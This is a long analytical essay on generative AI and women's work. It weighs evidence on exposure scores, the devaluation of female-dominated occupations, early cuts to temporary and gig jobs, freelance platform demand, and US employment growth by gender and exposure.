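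Some researchers try to account for adoption using records of how people use AI. Anthropic publishes such a measure for Claude, but it isn't independent of the exposure scores. Mouchel and colleagues explain that it scores a task as zero if the 2023 benchmark rated it as unexposed, even when people use Claude for it. The measure also gives zero to tasks with fewer than 100 recorded uses, and only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched scored above zero. People may do some of the other tasks with a different company's product.

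When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their scores to fit this usage data, exposure shifted towards better-paid work, including legal, financial and analytical jobs. This could shrink or reverse the gap in exposure between women and men in a country where men hold most of the best-paid jobs. Scores adjusted this way would also reflect differences in who uses AI, since Henseke found that men in Europe's most exposed occupations were more likely to use it than women in the same occupations.

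Exposure scores seem to predict where people take up AI. Murugan and colleagues found that the rate of generative AI use was about 19 percentage points higher in a country whose exposure was 0.10 higher. But part of this relationship may reflect wealth, because national income alone explained 77% of the variation in exposure, and people in richer countries also have better computers and internet connections.

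The scores also go out of date quickly. The ILO's index reflects what generative AI could do in early 2025. Mouchel and colleagues based their 2026 scores on an assumed system that could browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. Dwan-O'Reilly expects newer systems to change the size and speed of the effects more than the ranking of occupations. That is plausible for clerks, who already ranked highest, but less certain for professional jobs, which stay out of the top band mainly because they include tasks that once needed a person.

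The scores don't measure what happens to people who lose an exposed job, so two people with the same score can face very different losses. This is perhaps the most important omission for women. In London, the jobs in the top band are mostly between the 10th and 30th percentiles of earnings. Dwan-O'Reilly thinks these workers may find it harder to change occupation than exposed professionals, who are more likely to have savings and skills that other employers want. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that, in jobs at higher risk of substitution, the lowest-paid women more often moved into inactivity, meaning they neither had a job nor looked for one.

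Finally, the scores measure whether AI could do a task, and employers also decide which tasks they think are worth automating.

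## How the low valuation of women's work affects automation and pay

Seo and Chung argue that employers' choices about what to automate reflect the low value people put on work that women do. They make several claims, and each could be true without the others:

- People think AI can more completely replace work they see as "supporting".
- Much of women's work, especially unpaid care, attracts too little investment for AI to help with it.
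- Where AI does enter such work, a lack of data and misconceptions about the skill involved lower the occupation's value and standing further.
- Experts who help to train AI reduce their expertise to data, which could push down pay in their profession.

All of these claims rest on the devaluation thesis, which researchers tested long before generative AI existed. The evidence for that thesis is much better than the evidence for the claims about AI.

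### Why mostly female occupations pay less

In many countries, mostly female occupations pay less than others that need similar education. The low valuation of women's work is only one possible reason. *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (Levanon, England and Allison, 2009) and *The Feminization of Occupations and Change in Wages* (Murphy and Oesch) discuss most of the other explanations. *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch, 2025) examines one that applies to care work.

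| Explanation | Why mostly female occupations pay less | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | Employers value the work less because women do it | Pay falls after women enter, though the work stays the same |
| Queuing | Employers prefer men, so women get the jobs that men no longer want | Women enter after pay falls |
| Skills | Women who expect career breaks invest less in specialised training | The gap closes between workers with the same training |
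| Hours and conditions | Women accept lower pay in return for hours that fit around children | The gap closes between jobs with the same conditions |
| Bargaining power | Men have had stronger unions | The gap closes between workers with the same union cover |
| Public good | Many people who benefit from care don't pay for it | Care pays badly whoever does it |

Levanon and colleagues tested devaluation against queuing by looking at which came first, the change in pay or the change in the share of women. They followed 653 combinations of occupation and industry through six US censuses, from 1950 to 2000. In simplified form, their main model was

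ln(pay) = β × ln(women ÷ men, ten years earlier) + controls

Pay is measured as the median hourly pay of full-time workers. A negative β means that an occupation's pay falls after its share of women rises. The controls include education, likely years of experience and the occupation's pay ten years earlier. The model also compares each occupation with its own average over the whole period, so permanent differences between occupations such as nursing and filing can't produce the result.

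Levanon and colleagues estimated β at −0.015 for women's pay and −0.009 for men's. By these estimates, if an occupation went from one woman per man to two, women's pay ten years later would be about 1% lower and men's about 0.6% lower. With broader occupational categories, the fall was 1.5–2%. In another version of the model, occupations that were at least two-thirds female generally paid 6–10% less ten years later than mixed ones.

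They then reversed the model to see whether low pay came first. Over the whole period it had no significant effect on the later share of women, although there were signs of queuing in the 1950s and, in some versions, in the 1990s. (The paper's abstract swaps the definitions of the two theories, apparently by mistake.)

No source recorded how each occupation's skill demands changed over time, so Levanon and colleagues couldn't tell whether employers paid less for the same work once women did it, or simplified the work first and then cut the pay. Simplifying a job and then paying less for it is close to what Seo and Chung fear from AI.

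### Later tests of the devaluation thesis

Other researchers have looked for cases where women entered an occupation for reasons unrelated to its pay. Harris, in *Do Wages Fall When Women Enter an Occupation?*, used the rise in American women's education and employment between 1960 and 2010. As a result of this rise, the share of women grew most in occupations that educated women and men were equally likely to choose, such as psychology. It grew less in physics, which few women chose, and in nursing, where it had little room to grow.

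Fuchs-Schündeln and Spitz-Oener (2022), in *Does the Gender Composition of an Occupation Affect Compensation?*, used the fall of the Berlin Wall as a natural experiment. East and West German women had trained for different occupations, so the opening of the border suddenly changed the supply of women to some West German occupations much more than to others.

The table converts the main estimates to the same scale, a rise of 10 percentage points in an occupation's share of women.

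| Study | Setting | Men's pay | Women's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levanon and colleagues | US, 1950–2000, ten years later | 0.4% lower | 0.6% lower |
| Harris | US, 1960–2010, ten years later | 9% lower | 14% lower |
| Fuchs-Schündeln and Spitz-Oener | West Germany, 1985–99 | 9% lower | 2% lower, not significant |
| Liepmann and Hegewisch | US, 2015–24, between occupations | 2.0% lower | 2.2% lower |

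The figures for Levanon and colleagues assume that the share of women rises from 50% to 60%. Their estimate is much smaller than Harris's, probably partly because they controlled for pay ten years earlier, which removes most of any fall that had already happened by then. Harris found that men's pay was 8% lower and women's 7% lower in the same census as the rise in the share of women. Liepmann and Hegewisch compared similar workers in different occupations, so their figures don't show what happens to pay when women enter an occupation.

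Harris's estimates also include effects other than devaluation. If women's entry leads an occupation to adopt shorter hours or highly skilled workers to leave, average pay can fall even if nobody thinks less of the work. Harris has only suggestive evidence on how much of the fall comes from lost prestige and how much from changed conditions. In an earlier draft, the estimated fall in pay shrank to 4.5% for men and 8.6% for women after 20 years, so some of the effect may fade.

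Murphy and Oesch followed individual workers as they changed jobs. Moving from an entirely male to an entirely female occupation cost a worker 13% of earnings in Britain, 7% in Switzerland and 3% in Germany. The loss began where women held more than 60% of the jobs, and differences in skills and working time explained only part of it. It was much larger in the private sector than in the public sector, where formal rules give employers less freedom to set pay. This fits devaluation well, but Murphy and Oesch had to infer it from what their other measures didn't explain.

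The pattern has exceptions. Jurajda and Harmgart (2004), in *When Are 'Female' Occupations Paying More?*, found that mostly female occupations in East Germany paid both women and men more in 1995. In the United States, *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction* reports that the link between a rising share of women and lower pay had disappeared by 2015. But the link grew stronger over time when education was taken into account, so women's better qualifications may have offset a growing penalty.

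### Experiments that keep the work the same

In an experiment reported in *Occupational gender composition is related to occupational wages*, Taylor, Salim and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample what management consultants should earn. Everyone read about the same job, except that the occupation was described as 25%, 45% or 67% female. *In the battle of the sexes, the pay gap persists* (Hamm, 2026) reports that both women and men suggested close to $1,000 a year less for the 67% version.

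That would be a small difference, 1% of a $100,000 salary. The description also had little effect on how people saw the workers. This fits poorly with the version of the thesis in which people pay less because they think the workers are less able.

In *Are Occupations Associated With Women Devalued?*, Hart (2026) took three occupations and separately varied whether most of the workers were women and whether the work called for traits people associate with women, such as warmth, or with men, such as assertiveness. Hart found modest evidence that either a mostly female workforce or a need for "feminine" traits lowered a job's value by itself, and robust evidence that a job with both was valued less than a mostly male job needing "masculine" traits.

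Care work is done mostly by women and is seen as depending on warmth. Payroll work is also done mostly by women, but few people would say it depends on warmth. So the experimental evidence for devaluation is stronger for care, where AI can do little of the work so far, than for the clerical jobs that rank as most exposed to AI.

Occupations associated with women seem to pay less partly because they have less prestige. Wenhao Jiang, a sociologist at Duke University, analysed more than 127 billion words of American English from 1900 to 2019, according to the American Sociological Association's *Words Matter When It Comes to Wages, Prestige Linked to Female-Associated Jobs* (2025). As writers came to associate an occupation more with women, its prestige tended to fall, but its moral standing didn't. This loss of prestige explained about a quarter of the link between an occupation's association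 with women and lower hourly pay.

*Cultural Devaluation within Occupations* found a similar pattern in individual job advertisements in Japan. Those with more feminine language offered lower wages than others for the same occupation. But that language included mentions of family-friendly benefits, so some employers may have been offering convenient hours instead of higher pay.

People may undervalue software that looks female. In an experiment with 189 participants, a female-looking AI assistant received 10.25% less than a male-looking one for the same work, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less* (2026). Career breaks and childcare can't explain this gap, because both assistants were software. However, the experiment concerns the apparent gender of one assistant, not how people value a whole occupation.

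### How unpaid care is said to lower the pay of paid care

The link that Seo and Chung draw between unpaid care and low pay may exist partly because people think caring comes naturally to women and needs little skill. Jenkins (2025), in *The struggle for meaning in contemporary care work*, adds that people assume women do care work for love and so don't need much pay.

*Care Work and Care Jobs for the future of decent work*, from the People's Archive of Rural India, summarises a report that found a care pay penalty in several settings, a gap in hourly pay that skills, experience and qualifications don't explain. The report attributes this gap to the lack of recognition for unpaid care. That may be right, but the gap could also have other causes.

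Work isn't poorly paid just because people also do it for free at home. Many men fix their own taps, and plumbers are still well paid. Low pay for care work must have another cause as well, such as a belief that caring takes no training, or a customer with the power to keep the price down.

In Britain that customer is often the state. Jenkins describes how public bodies buy adult social care from providers that compete for contracts on cost. Care also has benefits that nobody pays the care worker for. If a home visit keeps somebody out of hospital, the health service saves money, but the care company can't charge it for the saving. Liepmann and Hegewisch cite this public-good problem as one reason care workers earn little from doing their job well.

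This explanation would apply even if most care workers were men, and it suggests a different remedy. If councils pay too little for each visit, a campaign to improve the image of care won't raise wages unless council budgets rise too.

### Whether employers automate work because they undervalue it

Suppose a medical secretary types letters all day but also notices when a worried patient's test result has gone missing. A manager who sees only the typing may conclude that software could replace the secretary. This mistake is plausible, and Seo and Chung's first claim depends on managers making it more often about women's work than about men's.

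However, low pay also gives employers a reason not to automate. The gain that an employer expects from new software is roughly

expected gain = hours saved × hourly pay − cost of the software − value of what the worker did that the software can't

Devaluation makes automation look more attractive by making the last term look smaller. But it also lowers hourly pay, so the employer saves less by automating. If software costs £8,000 a year and saves 500 hours of work, an employer who pays £24 an hour gains £4,000 before counting anything lost. An employer who pays £15 an hour loses £500 and will probably keep the worker. Seo and Chung's argument holds only if misjudging workers' skill affects employers' decisions more than the smaller saving on wages does, and their executive summary doesn't measure either effect.

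A sceptic could also argue that firms automate clerical work because it is digital and follows rules, whoever does it. The high exposure to AI of programmers, who are mostly men with well-paid and respected jobs, fits this explanation better than it fits devaluation. Cerquitelli suggests, based on exposure scores and earlier literature, that women in low-paid, mostly female occupations may face more automation and lower wages, but did not measure pay.

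To separate the two accounts, researchers could compare occupations that AI can do equally well but that have different shares of women:

automation = a × technical ease + b × share of women + c × pay

Automation could be measured as the share of working hours that firms have handed to software. If b is zero, the sceptic is right, but if it is positive, firms automate women's work more than its technical features and pay would predict, as Seo and Chung expect.

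Technical ease is hard to measure. The ILO's exposure scores began with judgements by workers and experts. If those people underrate the skill in women's jobs, the scores already contain that bias and the estimate of b will be too low. A better method would be to have software do a sample of the work and ask people who don't know which occupation it came from to grade the results.

An experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could adapt Taylor and colleagues' design by describing the same office job to managers as done mostly by women or mostly by men, then asking how many of ten posts software could replace.

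Changes in pay would be harder to interpret. According to the OECD, women's employment grew faster than men's between 2012 and 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, because women were entering traditionally male jobs. If pay in those jobs now falls, the cause might be AI or the arrival of women, since Harris found that such falls occurred decades before ChatGPT.

### Investment in AI for care

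According to Seo and Chung, the low valuation of women's work makes some of it too easy a target for automation and leaves some of it without any help from AI. Both can be true if they apply to different jobs, with clerical work at risk of replacement and care work short of investment.

The executive summary gives no investment figures, and a low total alone wouldn't show that women's work is undervalued. Developers may avoid much of care because it is technically difficult. A chatbot can't, for example, help somebody out of the bath. Unpaid care is also a difficult market, because a daughter who saves an hour looking after her father gains time but no money to pay for the software.

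A fairer test would use a task that is equally easy for AI in different jobs, such as writing up notes. Security guards are a more useful comparison for home-care workers than lawyers are, because guards also write reports and earn little, but most of them are men. If developers build better tools for lawyers' notes than for care workers' notes, the reason may be that law firms can pay more. If investors neglected care workers' notes but not guards' reports, the low valuation of women's work would be a better explanation than low pay.

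Too little investment in the technology means care workers miss out on help with paperwork, but it also lowers the risk that an employer will use the technology to cut their hours.

### Whether AI lowers the standing of skilled work

Deprofessionalisation is an occupation's loss of recognised expertise, autonomy and standing. Software could contribute to it by recording only part of what a worker does. In a home-care visit, for example, the software can log the arrival time, the medicine and the meal, but it may have no field for the twenty minutes spent persuading a man with dementia to eat. A council that pays for the visit and judges it by the log may decide that someone with less training could do the job for less money.

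Harris discusses a theory that makes this more plausible. In this theory, people outside an occupation can't easily see how much skill it takes, so they judge by who does it, and if they think women are less able, they underestimate the skill. A product that appears to do the same job would give them another reason to underestimate it. Jiang's results suggest that lost prestige can then affect pay, although about three-quarters of the link between an occupation's female image and its pay came from something other than prestige.

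AI could also have the opposite effect. Liepmann and Hegewisch describe research predicting that AI will take over some cognitive tasks and leave people more time for human contact, which would raise the value of social skills. Since women use these skills at work more than men do, the pay gap might shrink.

Their own results make this less likely for care workers. In business services, occupations that required one standard deviation more social skill paid 5.8% more. In care, they paid 2.3% more, an estimate that was not statistically significant. Cognitive skills raised pay in both sectors. These results suggest that a growing need for human contact won't automatically raise care workers' pay, though a significant result in one sector and not in the other doesn't prove that the two differ.

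These studies concern pay and prestige in general, not what happens after an employer introduces AI. To test for deprofessionalisation, researchers would have to follow workplaces that adopt an AI tool and similar ones that don't. They would have to record the qualifications employers ask for and how often workers are allowed to overrule the software, as well as pay, because a fall in pay alone could come from a tighter budget.

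### Experts who train AI

Seo and Chung are most tentative about AI training, saying only that it "could" contribute to devaluation and lower pay. Experts doing this work write good answers for a system to learn from, or grade the answers it gives. The developer pays for each answer once and can sell what the system learned to any number of customers. If those customers buy fewer hours from human experts, pay in the profession may fall.

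That happens only if the system learns enough to replace some of the experts' work and demand doesn't grow enough to make up for it. It is also fairly useless for one expert to refuse to train the system. A translator who refuses loses the fee, and her clients can still use the system that other translators trained.

The pay of people who train AI does not determine what happens to their profession. A developer could pay nurses generously to grade medical answers and still reduce demand for nurses' advice, or pay them badly and produce a system that nobody uses. LinkedIn's median of $51,000 for data annotators is therefore weak evidence about whether AI training lowers pay elsewhere.

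Mostly male professions such as programming also face this problem, since programmers supply the code and corrections that teach AI to program. The claim is about gender only if mostly female professions lose more from the same amount of training work, perhaps because they have less bargaining power. Researchers could check this by comparing pay in mostly female and mostly male professions after developers have hired a similar proportion of workers from each to train their systems.

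## Whether part-time, temporary and gig workers are cut first

Seo and Chung write that employers are more likely to cut outsider jobs than insider jobs when AI can do the work. They count part-time, fixed-term, low-paid and gig work among the outsider jobs, and write that women hold more of these jobs. They also expect AI to make work less secure in general, because employers will hire fewer people on standard contracts and will separate tasks from the professions that used to do them, which makes the tasks easier to buy as gigs.

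### Why employers would cut outsiders first

The labour economics paper *Insiders versus Outsiders* (Lindbeck and Snower, 2000) describes insiders as employees who would be expensive to replace. The firm would have to pay to dismiss them and to hire and train somebody new, and the remaining staff might make life hard for newcomers who agreed to work for less. Lindbeck (2011) identifies insiders with permanent employees and adds costs created by law, such as notice periods, severance pay and rules that the last people hired must be the first dismissed.

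Lindbeck and Snower used the theory to explain why unemployment persists, but it also suggests whom an employer will cut first when AI reduces the amount of work. Ending a job early pays only if

monthly loss from keeping the worker × months the loss would last > cost of ending the job

Suppose AI takes over so much payroll work that each clerk costs a firm £500 a month more than the clerk's work is worth. If notice and severance for a permanent clerk come to £6,000, dismissing the clerk makes financial sense only if the firm expects the loss to last more than a year. If a temporary clerk's contract ends in two months, the firm can let it run out, losing £1,000 but paying nothing to end the job. It can stop using a freelancer the same day. Leaving a vacancy empty is cheaper still, since the firm also saves the cost of recruiting.

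Firms seem to cut hiring first. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* describes interviews with finance and manufacturing firms in eight countries in 2022. In 23% of the firms, AI had reduced the number of jobs in the most affected occupations, but most of these firms moved people to other work or waited for them to leave or retire. Firms often slowed hiring in case the AI didn't work. Using American data, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also attribute to slower hiring the fall in junior jobs at firms that adopted generative AI. Neither study shows whether firms let temporary contracts lapse before they dismiss permanent staff.

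The theory gives much less reason to expect early cuts to part-time or low-paid jobs. If a permanent clerk works half the hours, the severance pay and the monthly saving both fall by roughly half, so the firm must expect the loss to last just as long before dismissing the clerk saves money. The same is true of low pay. An employer might still choose part-timers because it thinks they are less committed, but that would be due to prejudice, not the cost of dismissal.

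### Whether women hold more of these jobs

Political scientists have since widened the term "outsider". David Rueda counted people in insecure jobs as outsiders, along with the unemployed. Hanna Schwander and Silja Häusermann defined outsiders by risk, counting people as outsiders if others of the same sex, age group and type of occupation were often unemployed or in atypical jobs. By their definition, a woman with a permanent contract can be an outsider because of the jobs that similar women hold. Seo and Chung classify jobs rather than people, so their claim depends on who holds each type of job.

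Women are much more likely than men to work part-time in both the UK and the EU, but many part-time jobs are permanent.

Temporary work is more evenly divided between women and men. In Italy, about 1.28 million women and 1.24 million men had temporary jobs in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Employment fixed-term contracts down by 16 per cent compared with pre-Covid levels*, so women were 51% of temporary workers. Because fewer Italian women than men have jobs, a working woman is more likely than a working man to be on a temporary contract, but only slightly more women than men could lose one.

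Most ride-hailing drivers and delivery riders are men, while most workers on cleaning and care platforms are women. Because the mix varies by platform, a general claim that women hold more gig jobs is weak.

| Type of job | Do women hold more of them? | Does the cost of dismissal predict early cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time | Yes, by a wide margin | Not if the contract is permanent |
| Fixed-term | Slightly more, in Italy | Yes |
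| Low-paid | Usually | Not because of the low pay |
| Gig work | Depends on the platform | Yes |

Women's share is highest in part-time work, where the theory gives the least reason to expect early cuts, and closer to even in the temporary and gig jobs that employers can end most cheaply. This complicates Seo and Chung's argument, because grouping all four as outsider jobs makes it look as if women who work part-time face the risks of people on temporary contracts. Some do, because a job can be both part-time and temporary, and researchers would need to count those jobs separately.

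### Whether employers have cut outsider jobs more

The executive summary names no study for the claim that employers cut exposed outsider jobs first, and gives no country or size of effect. Testing it takes four figures, each the percentage change in a type of job after AI arrives:

extra change for outsiders = (exposed outsider jobs − unexposed outsider jobs) − (exposed insider jobs − unexposed insider jobs)

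Suppose temporary jobs fell by 10% in exposed occupations and 4% in unexposed ones, while permanent jobs fell by 3% and 1%. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations is 6 percentage points for temporary jobs and 2 for permanent jobs, so AI exposure was associated with an extra loss of 4 percentage points for temporary workers. The calculation includes unexposed jobs because firms also cut temporary staff in ordinary downturns, and those cuts would otherwise look like an effect of AI.

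The closest published comparison comes from South Korea. Kim (2024), in *The Labor Market Impacts of AI Technology*, presents research by Joseph Han of the Korea Development Institute. AI adoption had no significant short-term effect on total employment, but part-time workers were more vulnerable than permanent ones to its labour-saving effect. Firms that invested in automation tended to keep their existing workers and hire fewer new ones. This fits Seo and Chung's claim, but Kim doesn't say how large the difference between part-time and permanent workers was. Han's report also dates from 2023, too early to show much about generative AI. And comparing "part-time" with "permanent" workers mixes working hours with job security, so it doesn't show which made workers vulnerable.

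Other Korean figures fit the claim less well. The OECD found that older kinds of AI were associated with slower growth in full-time permanent jobs between 2018 and 2023, particularly in manufacturing, so workers in those jobs bore some of the early effects. It found no such link for generative AI. Full-time permanent employment grew by 2.4% over the period and total employment by 5.8%, so all other forms of work combined grew by more than 5.8%. The OECD's analysis of AI left out workers in those other forms of work, so it can't show whether their jobs would have grown faster without AI.

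Surveys of workers mostly support Seo and Chung. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Worker Type* found that in Britain, temporary, zero-hours and agency workers reported the most job insecurity and the largest financial losses from generative AI, while employees reported the least disruption. Daum's *Survey on AI introduction at work shows more negative impact on workers* reports a similar divide in South Korea between regular staff and non-regular, platform and freelance workers. But temporary workers had reason to feel insecure long before ChatGPT, so surveys about AI may pick up that older worry.

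A second Korean survey shows how loosely people can answer such questions. Asia Business Daily's *52% of Office Workers Say "Hiring Decreased After AI Introduction"* reports that 47.1% of respondents said their workplace had adopted AI or was adopting it, yet 52.4% said recruitment had fallen after AI came in. At least 5% therefore reported a fall without reporting any official adoption. Among people at workplaces with AI, 23.8% said their firm was cutting staff or planning to, and the figure was notably higher for low-paid non-regular workers.

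Part-time, temporary and gig workers may also get less help from AI. The OECD's *Reaping the benefits of AI for performance at work and job quality* found that AI users in non-regular jobs were less likely than others to report better performance or working conditions. This may be partly because employers have little reason to train workers who will leave within a few months.

### What has happened to freelancers

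The best evidence on workers without secure jobs comes from online freelance platforms, where clients can stop hiring immediately and researchers can see the job posts. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study of one leading platform by Demirci and colleagues. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators were introduced.

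An earlier study of the platform Upwork, described in *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), found that demand fell for text and coding work but not for image work. ChatGPT couldn't make images when it first came out, so this suggests that ChatGPT caused the fall. A general slump in freelancing should have reduced demand for image work too.

The losses for individual freelancers were smaller. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, with stronger effects among experienced freelancers. Insider-outsider theory helps explain why experience didn't protect them. Years of good reviews attract clients, but those clients can still stop hiring a freelancer without paying anything.

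Some freelancers gained work. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and found that total demand rose after ChatGPT's launch, with all of the growth in skills that AI complemented or didn't affect. Demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while demand for writing and translation fell sharply. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which describes the same research, the sharpest falls were in short-term jobs, and beginners lost work even in the fields where skilled freelancers gained it.

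*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses more recent data on firms' spending from Ramp, an American company that manages business spending and employs Stevens. Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025. Among the firms that had relied most on freelance work, spending on AI rose by only three cents for each dollar that spending on freelancers fell.

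These figures probably overstate AI's effect. Stevens chose firms that were already buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have stopped anyway. If a fifth of clients stop each year for ordinary reasons, 49% will have stopped after three years (1 − 0.8³). Firms picked for unusually heavy spending also tend to return towards normal, and Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users were spending significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some firms may have hired employees instead, which would benefit insiders and wouldn't show up in marketplace spending.

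The freelance studies estimate the first bracket of the formula, the change for exposed outsiders compared with unexposed ones, but not the second, the change for employees who do the same work. Humlum and Vestergaard detected no loss of earnings or hours among Danish employees, so freelancers seem to have fared worse. But this comparison is rough, because it compares freelancers on a global platform with employees on one country's payrolls.

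All these figures combine women and men. Women would lose more if they did more of the writing and translation and men did more of the machine learning. Revelio Labs found that women on Upwork charge less than men with comparable skills and reputations, so clients would save less by replacing women with AI and might be less likely to do it. If AI costs as little as Stevens estimates, though, the lower rates would rarely change a client's decision.

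### Whether AI makes more work insecure

AI could turn a profession into gig work. For example, a company might employ a translator to draft manuals, settle technical terms with the engineers and deal with complaints. If AI writes the drafts, the company may decide that it only needs a person to check them, and pay freelancers by the page to do that. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a similar change among people who already freelance, and argues that it could erode their skills in two ways: clients pay less for the skills, and freelancers who urgently need the next job stop learning anything in depth.

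However, tasks that are easy to hand to a freelancer are often easy to hand to software, since both need clear instructions and a result that somebody can check. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, calls their position an "adoption bind" because they work with the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. The company in the example may therefore buy page-by-page checking for a year or two and then stop.

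Figures from the Netherlands and Italy show no common trend towards insecure work. Dutch News' *On-call work grows as zero-hours ban nears in 2028* (2026) reports that 2.7 million people in the Netherlands had flexible contracts in the first quarter of 2026, 63,000 more than a year earlier. The number of permanent employees rose by 60,000. The number of self-employed people fell by 88,000 during a tax crackdown on sham self-employment, so flexible and self-employed work together shrank slightly. In Italy, the share of employees under 30 on fixed-term contracts fell from 48.1% in 2019 to 36.6% in 2025. Firms in both countries can buy the same AI, so national rules and the state of the economy probably explain more of the difference than AI does.

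Staffing firms in the United States say employers increasingly prefer temporary staff. CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Increasingly Favoring Temporary Staff Over Permanent Hires* also cites a Federal Reserve survey in which some districts reported that firms wary of permanent hires wanted more temporary and contract workers. AI could be one reason for that caution. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* reports that job postings fell more in countries with stricter employment protection, probably because firms that don't know what AI will automate hesitate to hire people they may struggle to dismiss.

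More temporary hiring now is consistent with the claim that employers cut outsiders first. A firm unsure how much work it will have in two years takes on temporary staff because it can let them go cheaply, so the workers it hires first can also be the first it drops.

### Outsider jobs that AI can hardly do

Many insecure jobs are in care, cleaning and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. The OECD lists cleaners and food preparation assistants among the occupations least exposed to AI. Seo and Chung's claim covers only insecure jobs that are exposed to AI, so it doesn't apply to many people in insecure work.

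Suppose employers cut 10% of exposed outsider jobs and 5% of exposed insider jobs, and no others. If 20% of outsider jobs and 40% of insider jobs are exposed, each group loses 2% of its jobs overall, even though outsiders in exposed jobs face twice the risk of insiders in exposed jobs.

Low pay, however, protects women less than it protects men, because Cerquitelli found that exposure is spread evenly across female-dominated occupations. A badly paid man is more likely to be doing building or warehouse work that a chatbot can't do, while a badly paid woman may well be a temporary receptionist or data-entry clerk. These clerical workers fit Seo and Chung's argument best of all the outsiders, because AI can do much of their work and their employers can end their contracts at little cost.

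AI could still affect the pay of cleaners and care workers. If clerks who lose temporary contracts start applying for cleaning and care jobs, employers can fill those jobs without raising wages.

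## What employment data show for women and men so far

In the United States, women's employment has grown more slowly than men's in AI-exposed occupations, according to *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), which Pew Research Center published on 22 October. We would expect this pattern if employers were replacing women's work with AI faster than men's. But Stanford University's payroll figures for young workers show a much weaker link between AI exposure and the gap between women and men, and women have recently taken most new US jobs.

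### Pew's analysis of 480 occupations

Smith scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much of their important work generative AI could do or help with. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), an article on the news site Fingerlakes1, lists scores of 0.70 for construction labourers, 1.14 for home health aides, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.10 for software developers. The least exposed occupation scores zero, though AI may still help with some of its work.

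The employment figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. Smith compared 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. The table shows how much employment growth differed for each extra point of exposure.

| Workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3% higher | 0.2% higher |
| High school diploma or less | 8.8% higher | 9.5% lower |
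| Some college, including two-year degrees | 3.6% higher | 6% lower |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.8% higher, not significant | 0.7% higher, not significant |

These figures are easy to misread as growth rates. Growth at a given score also depends on what happened in the least exposed occupations:

employment in 2023–26 ÷ employment in 2017–19 = a × bᴱ

Here E is the exposure score, a is the employment ratio at a score of zero, and b is the factor that multiplies it for each extra point. Men's employment fell by 4.9% at a score of zero, so a is 0.951, and b is 1.063. Each extra point raises the ratio by 6.3% of its previous value, so the effect compounds. At a score of 1, the ratio is 0.951 × 1.063, or about 1.011, so men's employment grew by 1.1% once the 4.9% fall is included. At the top score of 3.5, the ratio is 0.951 × 1.063³·⁵, or about 1.178, which is growth of 17.8%.

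| Score | Occupation with that score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The least exposed | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 0.80 | Carpenters | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| 1.64 | Bank tellers | +5.1% | +0.2% |
| 3.09 | Accountants and auditors | +14.9% | +0.5% |
| 3.5 | The top of the scale | +17.8% | +0.5% |

Smith reports the top and bottom rows, and the formula gives the rest. The figures are points on a fitted line, so the actual number of male bank tellers may not have grown by 5.1%.

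Women's employment changed by about the same amount in exposed occupations as in unexposed ones, while men's grew much more in the exposed ones. For women and men together, employment grew by 9.3% in the most exposed occupations and fell by about 2.6% in the least exposed. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the data would not show this pattern. If AI has hurt women as a whole, it has done so by keeping them out of the growth that men had in exposed occupations.

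The results for women without degrees look worse, but they too only show how employment varied with exposure. Employment was 9.5% lower for each additional point of exposure, but these women didn't necessarily lose jobs in every exposed occupation. If their employment had grown by 20% at a score of zero, it would still have grown by 8.6% at a score of 1, and would have shrunk only above about 1.8. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, writes that women without four-year degrees are losing ground in more exposed jobs, which is right if it means compared with similar women in less exposed jobs.

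### Why the pattern may not be due to AI

Smith doesn't claim that AI caused the gap. But the analysis compares women and men within the same occupation, so a slump in accounting that hit both equally would not explain the gap.

But occupations with nearly the same score can differ in other ways. Accountants score 3.09 and software developers 3.10, yet the jobs need different training and attract different people. If more men moved into software while women left it for reasons such as office hours, the gap at the top of the scale would widen even if AI had no effect.

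Percentages also exaggerate changes in small groups. If an organisation has 95 female secretaries and five male ones, hiring one more of each raises men's employment by 20% and women's by about 1%. This matters most for men without degrees, many of whom work in less exposed fields such as truck driving, construction and moving freight. Adkins notes that relatively few of them share in the gains in highly exposed jobs. Women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

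Changes in education can create a gap without anybody losing a job. Suppose a receptionist who left school at 18 retires, and her employer replaces her with a woman who has a degree. The number of less educated women in an exposed occupation falls by one, and the number of female graduates rises by one. Changes like this probably explain part of the 9.5%. Exposure made almost no difference to employment growth among women as a whole, so graduates must have roughly made up for the shortfall of less educated women in exposed jobs.

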